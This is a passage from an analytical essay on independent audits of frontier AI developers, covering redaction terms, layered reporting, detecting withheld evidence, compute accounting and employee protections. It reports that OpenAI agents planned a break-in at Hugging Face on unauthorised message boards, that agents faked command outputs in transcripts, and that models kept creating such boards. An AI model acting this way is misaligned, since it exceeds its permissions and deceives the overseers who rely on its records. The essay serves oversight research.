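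Redaction rights have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, and that METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence. On the same day as the heavily redacted report, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

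METR had also read the private version of the August report, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public version described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

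### The dispute over editorial control

In September, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In mid-October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, fearing that the findings could reveal trade secrets. Two people familiar with the discussions said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

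Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

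These replies only partly contradict the anonymous sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied only that it wanted to approve full texts. Reuters had seen a contract of a type already in use, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an auditor learns inside a developer is confidential, so a company with that veto has little need to approve the rest of a report. OpenAI's description of its standard practice also conflicts with its summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

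Auditors would still face some pressure under a better contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### The terms agreed in October and November

On 15 October, the week of the Reuters report, Anthropic announced terms for METR that were much closer to Amodei's promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access.

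Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the categories that can be redacted. NDTV describes the same three as material that METR will not see at all. If so, METR would rarely have any such material to redact.

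Neither account mentions information that could speed up other developers, which was Anthropic's reason for the November cuts. McCandlish says the November assessment began well before the embedded evaluations and is separate from them, so those cuts don't show that Anthropic has broken its October terms. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be better evidence of whether Anthropic keeps to those terms.

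SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has an unusually good reason to check this review before publication, because it could contain hazardous knowledge. A right to remove hazardous details would be enough to prevent their release, but Anthropic must approve the whole review, so it can also block a harmless sentence saying that its safeguards are weak. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider publication rights after this review.

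Apollo will publish two reports on its pilot at OpenAI, one about training incentives and the other about tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Under the disclosure terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo needs either an attestation from OpenAI or independent evidence to publish what it learns from employees.

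The ban on removing a finding just because it is unfavourable will be hard to enforce. An unfavourable finding about training usually rests on confidential facts about training, so OpenAI can almost always cite confidentiality instead. Apollo Research's right to explain the effect of redactions is more useful because Apollo doesn't have to prove OpenAI's motive. Apollo calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the pilot.

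Transluce has accepted a stricter limit and can't publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Suppose it found that the internal model in its pilot deceived testers five times as often as a released one. Its public report could describe only the released model. Transluce is allowed to say that OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it might see no need to if it words those conclusions to cover only released models. The internal model could matter more for safety because it may be newer and more capable.

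This table compares the terms. A dash marks a term that the sources leave open.

| Engagement | What the developer may remove | Can the auditor disclose the redactions? | Who receives a fuller version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | Yes; METR noted those it considered highly relevant | Each company, about itself |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Sensitive information | Not independently | OpenAI |
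| METR's report on Anthropic's pace, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them | Anthropic |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Information in narrowly defined categories | Yes, and METR can dispute them | – |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, 2026 | Anything, because Anthropic must approve publication | – | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions | – |
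| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions | Safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

None of these agreements is known to let the auditor publish everything after a delay. The protocols OpenAI announced for the November pilots include disclosure periods, but only in addition to its redaction rights.

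### Layered reporting

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish but too important for only the developer and the auditor to see. Layered reporting therefore uses two versions of a report. The full version goes to a few readers, such as a company's board or a regulator, who must keep it confidential and have the power to act on it. The public gets a shorter version.

Anthropic has used a form of layered disclosure for its own claims. When it released Mythos Preview, it said that the gains it could identify in the model came from human research, not AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that its most direct evidence for this was also the hardest to substantiate publicly, and that it had shared more with external reviewers than with the public.

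Who reads the full version determines what it can achieve. The 61-page report went to OpenAI, which could use it to fix the weaknesses but could hardly hold itself to account. A board committee is better placed to do that because it can question managers and may be able to delay a release. But its members are insiders and may lack the time or expertise to follow a long technical report. A regulator is more independent and can compare companies, if the law lets it demand the report and keep it secret. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see METR's full November report and suggests that it subpoena Anthropic.

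PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a preliminary METR proposal under which developers could share risk information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledges that disclosure could leak competitive information or discourage developers from looking for risks. A developer that must report every bad result to a regulator may run fewer tests, so the rules would also need to specify which tests it has to run.

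The short and full versions of a report can also leave different impressions, as those of Anthropic's August risk report did. To prevent this, both should give the same conclusion with the same confidence, and someone who has read both should publicly confirm that the short one is a fair summary. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report is a useful model because METR had compared the redacted draft with the full one.

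### What a fair redaction looks like

The invented case of the 3% error shows how an auditor can protect a secret without hiding a finding. The full report might contain this paragraph:

> We have high confidence that the developer's claim that graders never saw the model's reasoning is false. We read 600 grader inputs chosen at random from the whole training run, and 18 (3%) contained reasoning. All 18 came from tasks in which copies of the model bargain with each other over computing time. The developer introduced these tasks in May and credits them with most of the model's progress in long-term planning.

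A developer with broad redaction rights could reduce it to this:

> We read 600 grader inputs, chosen at random from the whole training run. The developer has since improved its procedures.

Both sentences could be true, but most readers would assume that the auditor had found nothing serious. A fair version would remove only the secret:

> The developer's claim that graders never saw the model's reasoning is false. We have high confidence in this. We read 600 grader inputs, chosen at random from the whole training run, and 18 of them (3%) contained reasoning. All 18 came from one kind of task. [At the developer's request, we removed a description of the task and its effect on the model, because it would show competitors a new training method. We agree with this reason. Nothing we removed makes the error less serious or our conclusion less certain.]

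A competitor learns only that the error was confined to one kind of task. Other readers learn what the auditor concluded, how confident it is and why some text is missing. The contract could also require the auditor to restore the missing text once the developer publishes the method or a competitor discovers it.

This is harder when the secret is the evidence. If the auditor had inferred the error from the design of the secret task and had no sample to report, the public version would contain no evidence. The note would then have to state that the conclusion depends on the removed text and that readers can't check it. The auditor could also give two levels of confidence, its own and the one that the published evidence alone would support.

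## How can an auditor tell whether confidentiality is hiding relevant evidence?

Suppose an auditor asks for a set of training logs and doesn't get them. The developer may have a good reason to refuse, such as that the logs describe a method rivals could copy. It may have left them out by mistake, because the employee who collected the records used too narrow a search. Or it may be hiding them because they would disprove one of its safety claims. In all three cases the auditor is missing the same logs, and the developer can say they are confidential.

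An auditor usually can't tell at first why information is missing, and learns most by testing whether the records are complete and then watching how the developer responds. A developer with a good reason to refuse can say what it is withholding and why, and it loses little by offering another way to settle the question. If the gap was an honest mistake, the developer can correct it once the auditor points it out. A developer that is concealing something has to stop the auditor from noticing the gap or from filling it.

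### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face includes a timeline of what the investigators asked for and what they received. OpenAI's agents had planned the attack on an unauthorised message board, and three investigators were to spend two days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They spent six days there over three visits, mainly because the first records were incomplete.

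On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts that it had selected, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. It also provided about 150,000 entries from the message board. After the investigators asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the records were.

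On 3 August they proposed a broader set of records that would let them find out, but offered to continue without it if the report described the limitation. OpenAI chose to continue without it, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble, and invited them back on 5 and 6 August. On that visit they learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like this can easily miss agents that helped prepare the attack.

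To measure the gap, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

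On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for agents that used the board. This brought the investigators' total to about 1,300. They drew another 100 messages and matched 99 of them to an agent in the set. They concluded that these agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly too confident, because one miss in 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 95%, but the share covered had certainly risen from 30%.

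The fuller records let the investigators trace the agents' joint projects from start to finish. A new search also helped them discover that at least 96 transcripts contained command outputs the agents had faked. The fakes they found were small experiments, but they show that a record may be false even when the developer hands over everything it has, because the AI under investigation may have altered it.

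OpenAI's conduct looks most like an honest omission. The company was still working out what had happened, confirmed an unwelcome result with a larger sample than the investigators had used, and then supplied most of what was missing. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Without their test, readers would have known that the transcripts might be incomplete, but not that they covered less than a third of the activity.

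Some evidence could not be recovered. On 6 July, while fixing a security hole, OpenAI replaced the software that hosted an earlier message board. OpenAI says this erased all the messages there. It also encrypted the main model involved in the attack and barred even its own researchers from using it. Both steps have innocent explanations, but they limited the investigation as much as refusing access would have. An audit contract could require the developer to preserve a sealed copy of the relevant records and models before repairing anything.

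### What the redactions and the scope left out

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators replaced some of the others with marked paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. That context may well be a trade secret, but it could also help explain why the agents behaved as they did. A person familiar with AI companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this kind of overlap between trade secrets and relevant evidence leads to arguments and redactions.

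The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about each redaction. If they had failed to agree on something important, the statement at the top of the report would have said so, so the investigators could warn readers without revealing the secret. However, the statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the text, and OpenAI had also set the dates and agreed on the seven questions that the investigation would answer.

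Those limits excluded some of the most important questions, including whether the break-in was part of a pattern. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. In November, ITPro reported that California's attorney general had sued OpenAI and alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The investigation can neither support nor refute that allegation. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication, and Redwood Research notes that checking the report's claims was outside their remit.

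Critics argued that an investigation on these terms was not independent. Some thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they realised the agents had started coordinating before the period they could examine properly. Others objected that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators had raised this problem themselves and said they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

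When asked about independence, they acknowledged that METR's need for good relationships with AI companies and their own worry about deterring future invitations had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions on the questions within scope, and one of them pointed out that the report stated that root causes were out of scope.

As critics say, OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, so the report can't be taken as a full account of what went wrong. But the critics underrate what the investigators did within those limits. If the investigators had withdrawn after the first visit, OpenAI would have had less reason to collect the other transcripts, and the public might never have learned about the faked outputs.

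### What a random sample can and can't show

The message-board test worked because the investigators chose the messages themselves, at random, and started from the board rather than the transcripts they had. Reading every one of those transcripts wouldn't have shown them how many were missing. Financial auditors looking for unrecorded debts similarly start with suppliers' invoices and check that each one appears in the accounts, because the accounts can't show what someone left out.

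Random samples can also reveal bad records within a collection, such as grader inputs that contain a model's reasoning. As with the samples of training episodes, the chance of missing every bad record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a sample of 300 gives these results:

| Share of bad records | Chance that 300 random records include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 95% |
| 0.1% | About 26% |
| None left, because someone removed them before sampling | 0% |

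Finding no bad records in a sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 1% of the records are bad, but weak evidence that the error never happened. If 0.1% of 10 million records were bad, there would be 10,000 failures, and the auditor would have about a 74% chance of seeing none of them in the sample.

A dishonest developer can mislead an auditor without removing every bad record. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 records are bad and the developer deletes 900 of them before the audit. The remaining 100 make up about 0.1% of the collection, so the chance that a random sample of about 300 records includes a bad one falls from 95% to 26%. A larger sample helps a little, but counting the records works better. If the system that schedules training jobs lists 100,000 attempts and the folder contains 99,100, the developer has to explain the difference. A cryptographic commitment to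 the logs made before the deletion would also expose it.

As in the message-board test, the auditor can draw attempts from the scheduler's list and ask for the log of each one. If 10% of the logs are missing, a sample of 30 attempts will include at least one missing log about 96% of the time. Missing logs may have an innocent cause, such as a full disk. But an accident is much less plausible if the missing logs all come from the same kind of task, or all disappeared in the week after the auditor's request.

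### Accounting for computing power

An auditor can also look for missing records by comparing the computing power a developer had with the work it says it did. A gap could mean that the developer left some work out of its records. Brundage and colleagues list the allocation of computing power among the non-public information that auditors should be able to see.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The developer's records show 4.6 million for training a new model, 1.6 million for serving customers, 0.6 million for tests and experiments, and 0.2 million for repairs and idle time. That adds up to 7 million, which leaves 200,000 chip-hours, or just under 3%, unexplained.

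This small gap could hide a lot of computation. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. At this rate, 200,000 chip-hours amount to about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Such a model would be weak by current standards, but a developer could also use the same computing power to further train a much stronger model.

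The auditor can check the large entries too. Training a model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of the chips' full speed, this would take 4.2 million chip-hours. The developer reported 4.6 million, which is plausible if the chips ran at about 36%. But if they actually ran at 40%, the developer has concealed about 400,000 chip-hours in this entry.

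To narrow this uncertainty, the auditor can measure the speed of the training code on a few chips and compare the developer's figures with outside records, such as purchase orders, cloud bills and electricity use. This gives a total that the developer can't easily edit. The total won't help much if the developer has rented chips through another company without disclosing it. Some important work is also too small to show up in the total, such as fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards, which may take only a few chip-hours.

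Accounts of computing use can show an auditor that records of some training are missing, but not what that training involved, such as whether a grader had read a model's reasoning. They are also commercially sensitive, because rivals would like to know how a developer divides its chips between projects. An auditor can reduce the exposure by asking for totals first and then examining a random selection of jobs on site.

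### Documents, interviews and a second auditor

An auditor who has both the private and public versions of a document can check whether the stated reason justifies each cut and whether the developer applies that reason consistently. If the developer publishes good benchmark scores but calls bad scores of the same kind confidential, confidentiality isn't the real reason for withholding them. The auditor should also compare the overall impression each version gives, since a public version can mislead without containing a false sentence, as METR found when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

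Interviews help an auditor find out which records exist. The Hugging Face investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and asked how the company had put the transcripts together as well as what the agents had done. An auditor can similarly ask several people, separately, where the system stores its logs, how long it keeps them, who searched them and with what terms. Honest employees will often disagree about details, but if three engineers describe a log that the developer's official list leaves out, the auditor can request that log.

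When a secret is too sensitive to show the main auditor, a second auditor may be able to examine it. For example, a government scientist with security clearance could read the full record of a biological test and check whether it supports the main auditor's conclusion. The second auditor should work from the main auditor's list of unanswered requests, because a developer that chooses the material can leave out the same evidence again. Someone other than the developer should also choose the second auditor. Even then, two auditors who rely on the same incomplete records will probably make the same mistake.

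### What an auditor can do after a refusal

An auditor should first ask for substitute evidence. OpenAI told the Hugging Face investigators that it could not feasibly reconstruct the time of each action in the transcripts. According to METR and Redwood Research's report, the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions and found that their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. This check took OpenAI very little work and let the investigators show how far the estimates could be trusted.

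A developer that withholds evidence on confidentiality grounds is more likely to be hiding something if it also refuses a substitute that would protect its secrets. Suppose 20 of 100 audited developers have something to hide. If 18 of those 20 refuse to hand over their logs, and 24 of the 80 honest developers also refuse because they have real secrets to protect, 43% of the 42 refusals come from developers with something to hide. The auditor then offers all 42 a substitute that would protect their secrets. If 15 of the 18 refuse again but only 3 of the 24 do, 83% of those who refuse twice have something to hide. The pattern should hold in real audits as long as the substitute protects the secrets, so the auditor should ask the developer what is wrong with a substitute before drawing conclusions from a refusal.

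If the auditor and the company can't agree on whether to disclose something, a third party may have to decide. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots include oversight and dispute resolution, but Transluce's final appeal is to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is part of the organisation that would have refused the request. A neutral mediator would be better placed to judge whether a claimed secret is real, especially if allowed to see the disputed material.

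Financial auditing has detailed rules for what happens if the evidence never arrives. Under ISA 705, a standard that auditors in many countries follow, an auditor whose client restricts the work must first ask the client's managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If those succeed, the audit has no limitation to report. If they fail, the result depends on how much the missing evidence could matter:

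- If it could hide a significant error in one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part.
- If it could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor should withdraw where this is practicable and lawful, and otherwise issue a disclaimer, which states that the auditor can't give an opinion.

AS 3105, the corresponding standard from the PCAOB, the US audit overseer, is stricter about restrictions the client imposes. If they significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. This makes sense because a client that blocks the auditor gives more cause for suspicion than one that lost its records in a fire.

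AI auditors could adopt these categories with few changes. If a developer withheld the logs of one training stage, the auditor could write that it found no sign of graders seeing the model's reasoning in the other stages, but could not examine that one. If the developer withheld all the logs, the auditor should give no opinion on whether graders saw the reasoning, even if the developer had been helpful in other ways. Listing clean results from the remaining evidence would mislead readers.

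Some evaluators already state such limits. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Mowshowitz quotes a term of Apollo Research's pilot that lets Apollo say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something its employees said, and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

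An auditor who draws an adverse inference goes further and treats the refusal itself as evidence against the developer. Courts sometimes draw such inferences, but cautiously. In US federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that a party destroyed them to keep them from its opponent. Neither auditing standard lets an auditor declare accounts false because evidence is missing. An "adverse opinion" requires evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong.

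An AI auditor should be just as cautious about calling a claim false, but it can call a claim unsupported much sooner. It could write: "The developer refused to provide the grader logs and three substitutes, and did not explain why. We place no weight on its claim." The auditor can write this without making a finding about the developer's motives, and it prevents the developer from benefiting from its refusal.

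### When the developer can end the audit

These responses work in accounting largely because the client needs the auditor's opinion. The SEC, the US markets regulator, generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has declined to give an opinion or has qualified it because evidence was missing. The company can dismiss the auditor, but it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement about the scope of the audit. The former auditor must state publicly whether it agrees with what the company disclosed.

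A developer in a voluntary audit has much less to lose if the auditor threatens to disclaim an opinion, because it can end the engagement or invite someone else next time. The auditor may then soften its wording or stop asking for a disputed record, even if the developer makes no threat. The Hugging Face investigators' account of their drafting shows that careful people who notice this pressure still can't avoid it entirely.

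An auditor can put some pressure on a developer by going public. A developer that wants to reassure investors or governments can't easily use an audit that its auditor has publicly called inconclusive. Apollo's complaint in December forced OpenAI to explain its position within days. But an auditor can do this only if its contract allows it, and it may not want to do it often. More than 200 researchers have now signed the evaluators' open letter, which, Reuters reports, also calls for protection from retaliation.

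Contracts could copy the rule for departing accountants. If an AI audit ended early, the developer would have to announce it within a few days, and the auditor could publish a list of the evidence it requested, noting what it received and which refusals were still in dispute. The list could describe each item in general terms, so it would not have to reveal secrets. Both sides should agree to these terms before the work starts, because a developer that wants to end an audit has no reason to grant the auditor new rights.

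Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A new auditor could be required to ask its predecessor about unresolved requests, as accountants commonly do. A developer that ended one audit over a request for logs would then face the same request in the next. The developer could still decline to have another audit, and a contract between developer and auditor cannot prevent that.

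## Can employees talk to auditors without breaching confidentiality?

Employees can tell an auditor confidential things if their employer has allowed it. Otherwise, they risk their jobs, and the two US laws that come closest to protecting them don't cover talking to a private auditor.

Auditors need these conversations because staff know things that aren't in any file. Test results don't show that a team dropped a planned test because the launch was close. A policy may require someone to review every monitoring alert, while the people who do the work know that nobody has opened the low-priority ones for months. Apollo Research points out that the danger from a model also depends on how the company around it works, including how it responds to worrying behaviour, and an outsider can hardly learn that without talking to staff. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, learned from OpenAI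 researchers that the unauthorised message boards went back at least to May.

### The rules in OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI's announcement, as ITPro quotes it, offers assessors "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work". The most detailed terms that anyone has published are Apollo's:

- Apollo may discuss confidential subjects only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and Infobae adds that formal conversations must go on record.
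- If an employee who isn't on the list gets in touch, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation turns to anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio.
- Apollo can't publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz quotes this term in full.

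Mother Jones reports that Transluce, too, can meet only researchers whom OpenAI has approved. Transluce has published no rule on interviews or attestation, but OpenAI's redaction rights would cover most of what an employee could tell the auditor. If Transluce includes interview requests when it reports which access requests OpenAI declined, readers will at least learn how many people it asked to meet but couldn't.

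OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for giving statements about things that assessors learn informally.

### One disclosure, step by step

Suppose a developer and its auditor have agreed to Apollo's rules. An engineer on the training team knows that in April her colleagues wrote a check to find grader inputs that contained the model's reasoning. The check flagged some, and in May the team leader dropped it because it slowed training. The engineer isn't on the approved list.

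1. She stops the auditor in a corridor and says, "You should ask about the grader check." The auditor has to cut her short and tell the company that she has made contact.
2. The company can approve her, offer her manager instead, or refuse. Whatever it decides, it now knows that she approached the auditor.
3. It approves her. In a recorded interview she explains how the check worked and which training run it covered. She thinks it flagged about 2% of the inputs.
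4. The auditor looks for evidence that doesn't depend on her memory, and asks for the check's output and a sample of grader inputs from that run. If they contain reasoning, the auditor can report this without mentioning her, subject to the company's redaction rights.
5. The output no longer exists, and the company won't open the run because it falls outside the agreed period. The auditor asks the company to attest that a check flagged reasoning in some grader inputs in April and that the team stopped using the check in May.
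6. The company declines, so the auditor can't publish what she said.

The auditor could still write: "The developer declined to attest to information from a staff interview about whether graders saw the model's reasoning. We could not establish this another way, so we give no opinion on training before June." Readers would learn that a problem is unresolved, but not whether the company refused because the engineer was wrong or because she was right. It is also unclear from the published terms how much of the subject Apollo could name in such a note, and readers would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation".

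Requiring confirmation is reasonable because the engineer may have misremembered, or the 2% may have been examples that her colleagues planted to test the check. Under US auditing standards, an employee's answers alone aren't sufficient evidence either, and a company's managers must sign written statements about the accounts. But if the managers refuse to sign, the auditor can't give a clean opinion and will ordinarily disclaim an opinion or withdraw. Under Apollo's terms, a developer's refusal to confirm affects only a few sentences in the report. A better contract would require the developer to confirm the statement, deny it with reasons, or say that it doesn't know.

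The notice rule in the first step probably does more harm than the attestation rule, because an employee with something unwelcome to say must let the company know she wants to say it. Many will decide not to speak.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a program manager.

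OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement from 9 October, in which the company's research leaders denied that the three were fired for raising safety concerns. They said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the rules involved. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to the contact with METR.

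The Journal's later, fuller account, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, begins with a suspected leak. On 1 September the news site The Information described a technique said to make OpenAI's Astra model more powerful while revealing less of its reasoning. OpenAI started looking for the source. Balesni says its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI dismissed them a week later.

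Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He had used both Signal and OpenAI's Slack to reach Greenblatt. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible. He says he removed company secrets first and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni recalls being told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

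Wang says OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

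It is unclear whether these three people disclosed any secrets outside OpenAI, or what their permission to talk to outsiders covered. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Both may be right, since an employee can have permission to speak to an auditor and still break a rule about how to do it. Disappearing messages protect a secret if someone steals the phone, but they also destroy evidence that could show the sender followed the rules. The public statements alone aren't enough to tell whether the dismissals were justified.

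The three fired researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. Balesni said some staff worry that the company will search their personal phones for messages to third parties, though CNBC (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this characterisation. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really happening. This is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, and OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

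Still, the fear is plausible even if OpenAI was right about every violation. Staff who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't tell which conversations are safe. Some will also remember that OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its rules for contact with auditors, without discussing anyone's dismissal.

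### What whistleblower law covers

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 US federal law, gives individuals immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

An employee who talks to a private auditor is not talking to a government official or consulting a lawyer. The act does allow a disclosure to reach an official "indirectly", so she might argue that she told the auditor in order to inform the government. Relying on that argument would be risky, because reporting a suspected violation must be her only purpose, and much of what an auditor wants to know, such as why a team dropped a test, involves nothing illegal. The immunity also applies only to trade-secret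 law and doesn't stop her employer from dismissing her. If she sues over retaliation, however, she may show the secret to her lawyer and use it in court under seal.

The immunity could protect the auditor's own staff from liability under trade-secret law if they came across a suspected crime inside a developer and reported it in confidence to the authorities.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, does address retaliation. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, for reporting certain dangers to:

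- the state's attorney general or a federal authority
- someone with authority over them at work
- another protected employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act's threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, but the reports go to the company's own management.

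Private auditors aren't on the list of recipients. The engineer in the example might not be protected even if she went to the attorney general, because she works on training and a dropped check alone is hardly a danger on that scale. She would have a better case if the developer had made a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, which the act forbids. California's general whistleblower law covers many more workers, but it too is aimed at reports to public bodies and within the workplace, and it doesn't apply when employers act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

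CNBC reports that California's governor signed bills in September 2026 setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. A registered auditor is still a private body, so employees who speak to one would gain protection only if the law also named auditors as recipients of protected disclosures.

Sharing a trade secret with the owner's consent doesn't violate trade-secret law, so employees don't need an immunity for conversations that the developer has authorised. Their legal protection depends mostly on how clearly the developer has consented.

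### A list, a channel and protection from retaliation

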